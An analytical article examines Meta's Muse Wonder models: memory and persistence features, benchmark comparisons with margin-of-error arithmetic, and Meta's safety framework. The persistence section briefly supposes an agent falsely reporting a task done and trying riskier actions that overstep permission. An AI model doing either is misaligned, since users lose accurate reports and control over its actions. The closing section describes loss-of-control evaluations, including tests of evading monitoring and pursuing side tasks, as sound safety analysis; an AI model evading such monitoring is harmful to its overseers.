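Muse, the consumer agent, did not switch to Muse Wonder on release day. Meta said the model would "soon" power experiences in the app and would reach subscribers first, but gave no date. On 16 October Le Recul still listed it as coming soon. The early reviews and download figures for Muse are therefore for an app running on Muse Spark. This is easy to miss in coverage such as *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026), which described Muse Wonder as Meta's attempt to give the app a competitive model.

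Meta promised to bring Muse Wonder to the app, but not Muse Wonder Full. It plans to use the model for tasks that need more intelligence and for generating "artifacts", a common industry term for finished items such as documents and small apps. Meta also intends to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses Muse. This suggests that free users may mostly get smaller models built using Muse Wonder, while Muse Wonder handles harder requests and serves paying users.

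Cost is a likely reason Meta started with subscribers. Veiga reported that Zuckerberg told analysts more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. If each account made one request a month as large as the $4.30 example, the total at API prices would be about $43 million a month. Meta's costs are presumably below its list prices, and many account holders will rarely use the app. But an agent that works around the clock, as Zuckerberg envisages, would make far more than one request of that size a month, and most of the app's functions are free.

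## Active Memory and Active Focus

Meta promoted Muse Wonder as a model for agents largely because of two abilities, which it named Active Memory and Active Focus. Meta defines Active Memory as "carrying important context about you across conversations" and retrieving the details the current task needs. Active Focus means that the model keeps working towards a difficult goal, trying another approach when one fails and adapting to new information. It is also supposed to ask for clarification when needed and check in before important actions.

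Meta particularly emphasised memory at launch. Loupia (2026) reported in *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* that the models are supposed to retain what matters to a user for months. The word "active" suggests that the new part is retrieval, since the Muse app already saved facts from earlier conversations in September. The model has to recognise when something the user said weeks ago is relevant to the task, even if the user doesn't mention it again.

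### What the model learns and what the product stores

A language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so the model itself retains nothing once a conversation ends. For an agent to use something in December that someone told it in October, other software must save the text or a summary of it and later put it back into the context window.

Active Memory depends on both the model and the product. Training can teach a model to search saved records at the right moment, rely on the newer of two conflicting facts, and apply what it finds. The product determines what gets saved, for how long, and whether the user can delete it. *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (Park, 2026) reports Meta's claim that it trained Muse Wonder to remember a user's context across conversations and to complete long tasks.

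Meta describes what the model should achieve with Active Memory, but not how Active Memory works. Meta does not say what the training tasks looked like, whether the model writes notes or searches transcripts, or how it resolves contradictions.

*Is Meta's Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?* (James, 2026) describes how a user found session logs and transcripts among the files on his Muse virtual machine in September. The Muse app was therefore keeping records of past sessions before Muse Wonder existed, but this doesn't show how, or how often, the agent consulted them.

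A later release gives better evidence of the model's contribution. Yang (2026) reported in *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* that on 6 November Meta gave all users of Muse and Meta AI specialised versions of its existing models, trained on the basis of Muse Wonder. These are presumably the specialised models that Meta promised in October, so many people now get Active Memory and Active Focus from models other than Muse Wonder. Meta said that in Muse the new versions forgot information needed for a goal 2.4 times less often. The app already stored facts, so a large gain from changing the model suggests that much of Active Memory is trained behaviour. However, Meta may have improved the storage at the same time, and it did not give the original failure rate, which could have fallen from 24% to 10% or from 2.4% to 1%.

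Developers who call Muse Wonder through the API get the trained behaviour, but they normally have to build their own store of memories for it to work on.

### How agents remember

The simplest method is to put the whole history into the context window. This avoids losing details to summarization and lets the model compare any two statements directly. At 5,000 tokens a day, Muse Wonder's window would hold about seven months of conversation. But agents also read emails, web pages and documents, which fill the window much faster. With a full window, each step costs about $4.19 if all the input is new, or $0.21 if all of it is cached.

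Long histories also used to make models much less accurate. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial assistants and long-context models with 500 questions about long chat histories, and the models lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to keep track of information over sustained interactions. Those models are now old, and Muse Spark 1.3's score of 98.1 on very long inputs suggests that current models rarely fail to find a passage when the request says what to look for. *LongMemEval* also tests whether a model recognizes that a newer statement has replaced an older one. This is a different skill from finding a passage, and a larger context window doesn't provide it, because the window will contain both statements.

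A method that takes less computation is to keep notes. After a conversation, a model extracts short facts, such as "allergic to penicillin", and the software adds them to later prompts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. For each new fact, the system looks up the most similar notes it already holds, and a model decides whether to add the fact, update an old note, delete one or do nothing. If the model misses an update, an outdated fact stays in the notes, and a bad update can merge facts about two people. Details that seemed trivial at the time are never saved. In the paper's test on long dialogues, the model answered about 67% of questions correctly with the notes and about 73% with the full conversation, but the notes used far fewer tokens.

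The remaining common method keeps full transcripts outside the context window and searches them. Software converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the search query. It then returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. For a query vector *q* and a passage vector *d*, the usual measure is

similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|),

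which is 1 when the directions match exactly. Transcripts preserve the original wording, the date and the speaker, at the price of storing more personal data. The weak point is the query, because this kind of search finds passages that resemble it, and the passage that matters may not resemble it at all.

Most products can combine these methods, for example by including a page of notes in every prompt and providing a search tool for everything else. The model's judgement matters most in deciding when to search and what to search for.

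### An insurance claim

An invented version of the insurance claim in Meta's launch examples shows where the difficulties lie.

In August a user asks her agent about train tickets and mentions that the family will be away from 1 September to 8 October. She also asks for help with a slow leak under the sink in her sister's flat. In mid-September she has the agent change the return tickets to 24 September. On 6 October a pipe bursts in her kitchen. She sends the agent photos and her insurance policy and asks it to file a claim. The policy excludes burst pipes in a home that has stood empty for more than 30 days, and damage from leaks the owner already knew about.

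The agent has to enter on the claim form how long the home had been empty before the damage. If it searches its memory once, at the start, for something like "burst pipe in kitchen", it won't find a conversation about trains. It will have to ask the user or, worse, guess. If it reads the form first and then searches for travel in September, it finds the August plan. Under that plan, the home would have been empty for 35 days when the pipe burst, and the insurer would reject the claim, but the family had actually been back for 12 days. The agent gets this right only if it also finds the September change and treats that change as replacing the earlier dates.

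A note about the sister's leak could do just as much harm. If the agent had saved "slow leak under sink, August", it might report an earlier leak in the user's own kitchen, because the note leaves out whose sink it was. The original transcript would prevent this mistake, but only if the agent opened it.

A good agent would use the later travel dates, check the user's email for confirmation that the tickets were changed, and show her the answer before sending it, because she could lose her cover over a false statement. To do this, the agent needs to work out from the form which old facts could matter, and not assume the first one it finds is correct. It doesn't need a remarkable memory for text.

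### MemoryBench

Meta's main evidence for Active Memory is MemoryBench, its internal test of long-term memory. The scores below appear in *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article in The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by AI models.

| Model | MemoryBench score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 85.6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.5 |
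| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.0 |

If the score is the percentage of items a model gets right, Muse Wonder failed on 14.4% and Opus 5.5 on 18.5%, so Muse Wonder made about a fifth fewer mistakes. That would be a useful improvement for an agent that uses its memory many times a day.

How much of the lead could be luck depends on the number of items, and Meta's paragraph on the test in its model card doesn't give one, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Suppose that each of *n* items is simply passed or failed, and that two models pass shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. If their results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

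1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*).

For Muse Wonder and Opus 5.5 this gives the following margins, to compare with a lead of 4.1 points.

| Number of items | Size of the lead in items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | ±10.3 points |
| 250 | 10 | ±6.5 points |
| 500 | about 20 | ±4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 41 | ±3.2 points |

On these assumptions, Meta would need about 630 items for the lead to exceed the margin. Fewer might be enough, because models tend to fail on the same hard items, and Meta may have run each item several times. Without knowing the number of items, the lead is some evidence that Muse Wonder is better at this test, but nobody outside Meta can tell how strong that evidence is. Meta did report sample sizes and confidence intervals for a model from July, in an appendix to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

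A larger doubt would remain even with more items, because Meta designed the test. Its researchers knew what earns points on MemoryBench and could have trained the models on similar tasks, even unintentionally. They also decided how the rival models received the stored conversations. Such choices can easily change a score by four points. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Park notes that Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5 in Meta's results but 53.1 on the official leaderboard.

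The tie between the two Muse models is also odd, since Muse Wonder Full earned most of Meta's first places on other tests. Perhaps both had the same memory training, and extra general ability adds little to it. Or the remaining items may be too ambiguous for any model to answer reliably.

No outside test of memory across separate conversations seems to have included either model by early December. Artificial Analysis lists the ten tests in version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, and the closest is AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. The Stochastic Parrot ran its own test of 24 recall questions but couldn't include Muse Wonder. The test software blocked the call because it only sends requests to services that agree not to keep the data. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered every question correctly.

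Those perfect scores illustrate a complaint in *BeyondRetrievalBench*, a paper on memory in long-context models. It argues that most existing benchmarks test whether models can locate and reproduce particular facts. They measure much less of "functional memory", in which a model turns what it has read into something it can use for a later task. In the insurance example, a model needs only retrieval to recite the August travel dates, but it needs functional memory to realise that the claim form makes them relevant. Any test will need questions that require functional memory if it is to separate current models, and it would help to know how many MemoryBench contains.

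The closest outside evidence comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional work. It includes 50 tax assignments spread over 1,789 files, in which agents have to investigate client records and spot issues the client may have overlooked. Muse Wonder passed 6% of its attempts, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% but behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2%, Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Sonnet 5.5 at 10.8%. All the figures are low because an attempt passes only if it reaches 95% on the grading criteria. The test also depends heavily on tax knowledge, so it can't refute Meta's memory result. But Muse Wonder's lead over the Claude models doesn't carry over to this task, where agents must find the important facts in many files without being told which ones matter.

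### Active Focus as a loop

Active Focus concerns what an agent does when its plan fails. The agent works out the cause, then changes its approach or asks the user, and continues. Keverenge also mentions recovery from the model's own mistakes, which is harder because the agent first has to notice them.

In the insurance example, the insurer's website might reject the photos because the files are too large. The agent can shrink them and try again. The form then requires a plumber's invoice, but the agent finds only a quote in the user's email. It could write to the plumber, ask the user whether she has a paper copy, or submit the claim and add the invoice later if the insurer allows that. Then the site logs the agent out, and the agent has to fill in the form again. A weak agent tends to repeat the step that failed, give up, or report that it has filed the claim when it hasn't.

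Persistence also relies on memory. If compaction drops the failed attempts from the record of a long task, the agent will probably repeat them.

When discussing coding, Meta says it trained both models on diverse, long-running tasks so that they could keep making progress through repeated testing and revision. It does not separately explain how it trained them for Active Focus. Long tasks probably help because they give a model setbacks to recover from. If reinforcement learning rewards the final result, it strengthens the whole sequence of actions that led to success, including those recoveries. Software suits this kind of training because tests fail often and show at once whether a fix worked.

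Meta evaluates focus with the FocusBench benchmark and sustained execution with SWE-Marathon. Its announcement doesn't explain what counts as focus in FocusBench. To match Meta's definition, the benchmark would need to measure how often a model finishes a task after a setback and whether it stops when it should. A test that counted only finished tasks would favour a model that never stops to ask questions.

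According to Yang, the November models raised the Muse app's completion rate by 67% on everyday tasks in which something unexpected happened. If this is a relative increase, the earlier models completed at most 60% of these tasks, because a higher rate multiplied by 1.67 would exceed 100%. If Meta meant percentage points, they completed at most 33%. Either way, the models that ran Muse in its first weeks failed on at least two in five of the tasks Meta chose for this comparison. That is a high failure rate for a product meant to run errands unattended, and it makes the improvement easier to believe.

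### Persisting and stopping to ask

The two halves of Active Focus conflict. Suppose each new approach has a 30% chance of working and a 2% chance of doing something the user wouldn't have allowed. An agent that tries up to five approaches instead of one raises its chance of success from 30% to about 83%, but it also raises its chance of overstepping from 2% to about 5%. In practice, later attempts are probably riskier than the first, because the agent tries the obvious, permitted methods before the unusual ones.

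Asking the user lowers that risk but can delay the task. Park reports that Meta recommends Muse Wonder for agent runs that last several hours, and few users will want to watch a screen for that long. An agent that stops with a question after ten minutes may sit idle for hours. It can reduce the delay by asking all the questions it can foresee at the start and by working on other parts of the task while it waits. The insurance agent could ask about the invoice and fill in the rest of the form in the meantime.

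The right threshold for asking permission depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the user could undo it. An agent can shrink a photo without asking, but it should ask before submitting a signed statement to an insurer, even if it is 95% sure of the dates. Muse Spark 1.3 already set the threshold at irreversible actions.

Sentinel provides a second check on the model's judgement, but only in the Muse app. Meta trained the model to keep going, and a company that builds its own agent on the API relies on that same model to stop at the right point unless the company adds its own controls.

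## Meta's launch benchmarks against GPT-6 Astra and Claude

At launch, Meta published both models' results on 14 tests alongside those of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Nine tests cover personal and professional agents, four cover coding, and the last is a composite score from Artificial Analysis. The comparison includes no Gemini model. Meta says the two models achieve "state-of-the-art results across key benchmarks" for agents, memory and coding, but this is true for only about half of the tests.

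### The 14 results

The next table compares Muse Wonder Full with Opus 5.5, its closest rival, on nine of the 14 rows. The scores come from *小扎打赢AI翻身仗？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

| Test | What it asks for | Muse Wonder Full | Claude Opus 5.5 | Full's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal work from source documents | 13.1 | 4.2 | +8.9 |
| Vals Finance Agent V2 | Financial research | 59.1 | 58.6 | +0.5 |
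| MemoryBench | Long-term memory | 85.5 | 81.5 | +4.0 |
| OSWorld V2.1 | Operating a computer, with partial credit | 78.4 | 81.8 | −3.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Changing existing software | 79.0 | 74.2 | +4.8 |
| SWE-Marathon | Long software projects | 57.5 | 46.3 | +11.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a terminal | 57.1 | 59.6 | −2.5 |
| ProgramBench | Building programs from scratch | 59.0 | 70.5 | −11.5 |
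| Intelligence Index 4.3 | Artificial Analysis's composite | 56 | 58 | −2 |

The other five rows are agent tests. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that Meta beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the one that covers business workflows.

According to *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시*, one of the two Meta models comes first on seven rows of the full table and Opus 5.5 on six. The remaining first place went to GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. In direct comparisons with Opus 5.5, The Stochastic Parrot counted eight wins and six losses for Muse Wonder Full. Since the two split the coding tests evenly and Opus 5.5 won the composite, Full must have won six of the nine agent tests, so its lead comes from the area Meta was targeting.

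An eight-to-six split is weak evidence that either model is better. If each row were a coin toss, a given model would win at least eight of 14 about 40% of the time. The actual results aren't random, however, and some of the margins are large.

The results are worse for Muse Wonder, the model that developers can call through the API. It beats all three rivals on only four rows, and against Opus 5.5 it wins five and loses nine. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks before Muse Wonder at the same prices, which Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* as $4 per million input tokens, $20 for output and $0.20 for reading cached input. Going by Meta's own table, a developer who pays by the token would need a specific reason to choose Muse Wonder, such as its memory score.

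### Law and programming

The Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tests whether a model can produce a finished piece of legal work from source documents and detailed instructions. Muse Wonder Full's score is more than three times that of Opus 5.5, but both scores are very low. If they are percentages of tasks completed to the required standard, Full fails 87 tasks in 100 and Opus 5.5 fails 96. That is a real difference in ability, but a law firm would have to check everything either model produced.

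DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 code repositories in five programming languages. The model has to navigate a large existing project and change it. According to Tenten, a site for developers, a model passes a task only if handwritten functional tests confirm that the change works and handwritten regression tests confirm that it hasn't broken anything else.

Muse Wonder Full leads Opus 5.5 by 4.8 points on DeepSWE and GPT-6 Astra by 4.9. Each lead equals between five and six of the benchmark's 113 tasks. With one attempt per task, the formula used above for MemoryBench gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. Meta must have averaged several attempts, because no whole number of passes out of 113 comes to 79.0%. Averaging reduces the luck in individual attempts, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark's designers chose.

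When Meta reported DeepSWE results for Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it ran its own model in mini-swe-agent, the harness that the public DeepSWE leaderboard uses for every model, and copied its rivals' scores from that leaderboard. Tenten noted that Muse Spark 1.3 was not on the leaderboard, and that Meta gave no uncertainty range for its score, although the leaderboard publishes one for each model. Tenten thought Meta could fairly say that its run had beaten the leaders, but not that DeepSWE had verified the win. If Meta used the same method in October, the DeepSWE row at least compares models in the same harness.

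On ProgramBench, where the model builds a program from scratch, Opus 5.5 beats Meta's model by 11.5 points, more than twice Meta's lead on DeepSWE, so neither model can be called better at coding in general.

### SWE-Marathon

Meta's largest lead among these rows is on SWE-Marathon, where Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5%, Opus 5.5 46.3% and GPT-6 Astra 42.5%. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, however, Park found Full at 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Meta left out of its table, at 51.3%. Full ranks first in both, but its lead is 11.2 points in Meta's table and 1.8 on the leaderboard.

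Those leads differ by 9.4 points, of which 4.4 come from Full's own lower score and 5.0 from the stronger runner-up. A lead of 1.8 points could represent very little work. On a benchmark of 50 equally weighted projects, for example, it would be less than one project.

The harness could explain part of the change in Full's score. Meta ran the models in different harnesses, with GPT-6 Astra in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code, so the row compares complete coding agents rather than models alone, as Huxiu pointed out.

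To see what that does to the lead, write *s*(*m*, *h*) for the score of model *m* in harness *h*, and let *C* be some common harness. Assuming that Full ran in Muse Code, Meta's lead over Opus 5.5 is

*s*(Full, Muse Code) − *s*(Opus, Claude Code) = [*s*(Full, *C*) − *s*(Opus, *C*)] + *g*(Full) − *g*(Opus),

where *g* is the number of points each model gains by moving from *C* to its own company's harness. Only the part in square brackets is a difference between the models. If Muse Code added nine points to Full and Claude Code added three to Opus 5.5, the harnesses would supply six of the 11.2 points. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

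The effect could easily be large on long projects. A harness controls when the record of earlier work is shortened, how much of a failed test's output the model receives, and how long the agent may continue. Limits on time and computing power also matter. If a project takes 20 minutes to compile and the harness stops every command after 15, no model can pass. The software engineer Osmani described readers raising this concern about an earlier Muse model. He called it a community observation, not an audited finding, and asked Meta to publish the exact harness and resource limits with its scores.

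Testing each model in its own company's tool is reasonable, because programmers buy the two together. Running every model in the same harness isn't neutral either, since Meta trained its models to work well in Muse Code. Meta's comparison may be more useful than a common-harness test for someone choosing between a Muse Code subscription and Claude Code.

### Rivals and subjects missing from the table

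Meta naturally left out Sonnet 5.5, since companies usually compare flagships and Anthropic sells Sonnet as a step below Opus. The SWE-Marathon results show that a model can beat Opus without beating Sonnet, which readers would not expect from that ranking. Le Recul's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 contre Muse Wonder Full* (2026) also found the two models level on the Intelligence Index, with each winning five of its ten tests. Sonnet 5.5 is available from $20 a month, compared with $50 for Muse Wonder Full.

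LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) likewise puts Meta's models level on paper with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and behind Opus 5.5. Meta's table omits both Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It includes Fable 5.1, but Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 outperforms that model and costs less, so Fable 5.1 adds little competition.

Google's absence from Meta's comparison matters most on DeepSWE. On 4 September, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 shared first place on the public leaderboard, at 74%. Muse Wonder Full scored 79.0, so it would still have ranked first if Meta had included Gemini, but the comparison would have shown that a model from Google's "Flash" line did about as well on this test as the two flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic.

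In October, Meta compared its models with the newest Claude, which it had not done in July or September. The October table is a harder test than the earlier comparisons, and Meta published six rows in which Opus 5.5 came first.

The choice of subjects also affects the result, because the table has no separate row for mathematics, GPT-6 Astra's best subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A table made up mostly of agent and coding tests will therefore make Astra look weaker than a broader one would. The selection is reasonable because Meta sells its models for agents, but it doesn't show that Muse Wonder Full is the better model in general.

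### The Personal Superintelligence Index

Meta also combined seven tests into its own score, the Personal Superintelligence Index. A composite score is convenient for summarizing results, but its creator chooses the tests and their weights.

With equal weights, each of seven tests contributes a seventh of the total. A lead the size of the one on Harvey LAB would add about 1.3 points to the index, while one the size of the lead on Vals Finance Agent would add 0.07. Tests on which scores vary widely therefore influence the ranking more than tests on which the models are close, and replacing a test with widely varying scores could change the order.

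In its model card, Meta calls its runs of rivals' models "best-effort", meaning that it tried to set them up properly but doesn't promise that they performed as well as they can. Meta said more explicitly in its methodology notes for the first Muse Spark that its tools and instructions might not suit other companies' models, so the results might fall short of those models' best performance.

The error this warning describes mostly runs in one direction, because Meta's engineers know how to get the best out of Muse Wonder and have less practice with Claude. Averaging the scores doesn't remove this kind of error. If seven tests each had an independent random error of about four points, the errors would partly cancel out, leaving an error of only about 1.5 points in the average. But if an unsuitable set-up lowered Opus 5.5's score by four points on every test, its average would also be four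 points too low.

Two earlier cases give a rough idea of how much the set-up can affect scores. Muse Wonder Full's SWE-Marathon score differs by 4.4 points between Meta's table and the public leaderboard, and Meta's August and September figures for Muse Spark 1.2 on DeepSWE differ by 4.3 points. So it seems sensible to treat any lead below about five points as unproven.

By that rule, Meta's leads on DeepSWE, MemoryBench and financial research are too small to rely on, as are Opus 5.5's leads on OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. Muse Wonder Full still has a clear lead on legal work, and Opus 5.5 has one on ProgramBench. The gap on SWE-Marathon is large enough in Meta's table but not on the public leaderboard.

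### Do the gains generalise?

Programmers complain of "benchmaxxing" when a developer tunes a model so closely to popular tests that its scores rise faster than its usefulness. Meta had good reason to expect this accusation after Llama 4, and its announcement includes data meant to rebut it.

The evidence is a plot of Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several effort levels, with scores on targeted tasks on the horizontal axis and scores on untargeted tasks on the vertical axis. Muse Wonder Full sits above the trend that Meta drew from Muse Spark 1.3. A benchmaxxed model would sit low and to the right, with high scores on targeted tasks and poor scores on others.

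A plausible cause is that Muse Wonder came from a separate and larger pretraining run. Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview, reported by 华尔街见闻, that Muse Spark versions 1.0 to 1.3 shared the same pretrained base and that Meta improved them mainly through further reinforcement learning. More pretraining should help on all sorts of tasks, including those nobody had in mind. The DeepSWE scores fit this account. Muse Wonder Full scored only 3.6 points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on that benchmark, so if the new model is a big advance, most of the improvement must be on other tasks.

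However, the same history makes Muse Spark 1.3 a favourable baseline for a new model. Several rounds of reinforcement learning on one base may have pushed its scores on targeted tasks unusually far ahead of its general ability. A new model could look broad next to it and still be less broad than Claude or GPT-6.

The shape of the trend is another problem. Scores can't go above 100%, so progress on easier tasks slows as a model approaches the top, while scores on harder tasks keep rising. A common way to model this is

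score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))),

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose that the untargeted tasks are harder than the targeted ones by 2 on this scale. A model that scores 50% on targeted tasks will then score 12% on the others, and one that scores 73% will score 27%. A straight line through those two points predicts about 37% for a model that reaches 88% on targeted tasks. The formula gives 50%. The stronger model would beat the trend by 13 points without generalising any better than before.

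This can't happen where the two models have equal scores on the targeted tasks, because comparing them there doesn't require extending a line. The plot is most convincing in that range and least convincing beyond Muse Spark 1.3's highest score. Each part can have only a few points, because there are at most six effort levels, from "minimal" to "max".

"Untargeted" could also mean several things. If Meta trained a model to repair Python programs and then tested it on Java, the test would be untargeted only in a narrow sense. A test could have leaked into the pretraining data. That would favour the newer model if its larger training run included more of the internet, and partial memorisation would look like generalisation.

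To let others check the argument, Meta would have to publish:

- the tests in each group, the number of items in each test and the weights in each average;
- its rule for calling a task untargeted, and whether it fixed the groups before it saw Muse Wonder Full's scores;
- the exact scores at each effort level, with margins of error;
- the same results for Muse Wonder and for at least one rival.

The last item matters because the complaint about benchmaxxing is about how companies compare. As it stands, the plot can show at most that Meta's new model is broader than its previous one, not how either compares with Opus 5.5.

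Meta could easily provide most of this. Its July report gave sample sizes for Muse Spark 1.1 and included an appendix on test configurations and harnesses. The report is more than 110 pages long, although much of it concerns safety, while the Muse Wonder model card has 13 pages by Park's count.

Outsiders can also investigate the question without Meta's data by using tests that nobody had published before 12 October, since Meta can't have trained the released models on them.

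## Meta's safety assessment of the models

Meta's model card for Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full covers their risks and scores. The day after the release, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full, without safeguards, would reach Meta's "high" threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower" in all three areas it assessed.

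### The framework behind the ratings

The ratings come from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company first published under another name in February 2025 and rewrote in April 2026. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. The chemical and biological category covers help with making weapons, and the cybersecurity category covers large-scale scams as well as attacks on computer systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

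For each category, Meta writes threat scenarios, such as one in which a small group with little training learns to do complex biological work. Its evaluators test whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. They first test the model without safeguards and with tools that make it more capable, to estimate the most harm it could do. They then assess the risk that remains with safeguards on.

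| Rating before safeguards | Meaning | What Meta requires |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any scenario | Meta may release it, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Tighter protection of the weights, and release only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
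| Critical | Merely continuing development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and safeguards could not prevent it | The same condition for release, and further development only while catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |

In the 2025 version, a "high" rating meant "Do not release" and a "critical" rating meant "Stop". Meta replaced these instructions with "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with mitigations". It also widened the test for both ratings, which previously applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. More models should therefore be rated "high", but that rating no longer prevents their release.

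The new rule is reasonable for a model on Meta's own servers, where the company can filter requests and close accounts. But it makes release depend on Meta's judgement that its safeguards work. Meta assigns that judgement to Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models, and to a director of alignment and risk whom he supervises. Meta keeps some safety tests away from the teams that train the models, and its board has general oversight, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a release.

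### Chemical and biological misuse

When Meta says it "could not rule out" a risk, it is claiming less than that the model can help build a weapon. Meta designs its first tests to show that a risk is absent. If a model does too well on them, for example by matching specialists on relevant laboratory knowledge, Meta can't rule out the risk and investigates further. In July, Meta had reported that an earlier Muse model, Muse Spark 1.1, also reached the high threshold before safeguards were applied.

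One of the two main groups of safeguards is safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), this training taught the first Muse Spark the reasons behind the rules so that the model could handle cases the rules didn't mention.

Classifiers are separate models, usually much smaller, that check the main model's inputs and outputs. Developers train them on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier scores each new text, and the surrounding software blocks any text that scores above a cut-off. Checking outputs helps when a user disguises a harmful question, because a dangerous answer may still be easy to recognise. Some classifiers check whole conversations, since a user can split one dangerous request into several that look harmless.

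A stricter cut-off catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that ten requests in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 0.1% of harmless requests. In every two million requests, it would on average miss one dangerous request and block about 2,000 harmless ones, many of them probably from students and scientists.

As an example of its safeguard requirements, Meta says a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for biological weapons. The minimum is 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards.

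Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions and each attempt has a 60% chance of working. With one attempt per question, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With five attempts per question, it is (1 − 0.4^5)^10, or about 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, and unsafe answers may still fall far short of what is needed to build a working weapon. But because repeated attempts can help so much, a company also has to notice users who keep trying. Meta says that it monitors its safeguards after release and may require higher refusal rates from more capable models. Readers can't tell from a rating of "moderate or lower" how far above the minimum Muse Wonder Full scored.

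These protections are much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. Meta therefore assesses open models on the assumption that attackers can retrain them. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for a small open model, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

### Cybersecurity

Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find hidden text. If the model's chance of solving them within ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This first screen is cautious because, if every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 13% would be enough to reach the threshold (1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75).

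Meta provisionally rates a model "high" if it reaches the threshold, and holds back the release until it has run harder tests. The rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model broke into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off its standard defences, or produced a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the high threshold in this category before safeguards. Muse Wonder Full is much better at programming, so it is probably at least as capable of attacks. However, Pogorelec mentions a high finding before safeguards only for chemical and biological misuse.

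Refusals are harder to get right in cybersecurity than in biology, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in code. Pogorelec reports that Meta trained the new models to refuse requests that assist harmful acts while still supporting defensive work. As evidence, Meta published a chart of results on a "Cyber Misuse Refusal Benchmark". Such a score is only useful alongside the share of legitimate requests the model refuses, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Meta acknowledges over-blocking as a problem in its framework and plans to give some trusted customers more access.

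### Loss of control and honesty

Meta added loss of control to the framework in April. The company focuses on two ways loss of control could begin: safety tests could stop predicting how a model behaves after release, or people could lose the ability to monitor the model while it is in use.

Meta first checks whether a model has certain abilities, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a competing side task without doing the main task noticeably worse. Models with any of these abilities go on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or reliably evading a monitoring system. Muse Wonder Full's results on long software projects suggest that it has at least the first ability, so its rating probably depends mainly on the harder tests.

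Meta also measures how models tend to behave. Its example standards are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. MASK measures honesty by comparing what a model says when pressured to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. Neither standard is demanding for an agent that sends emails and spends money, though Meta says both are illustrative and may change.

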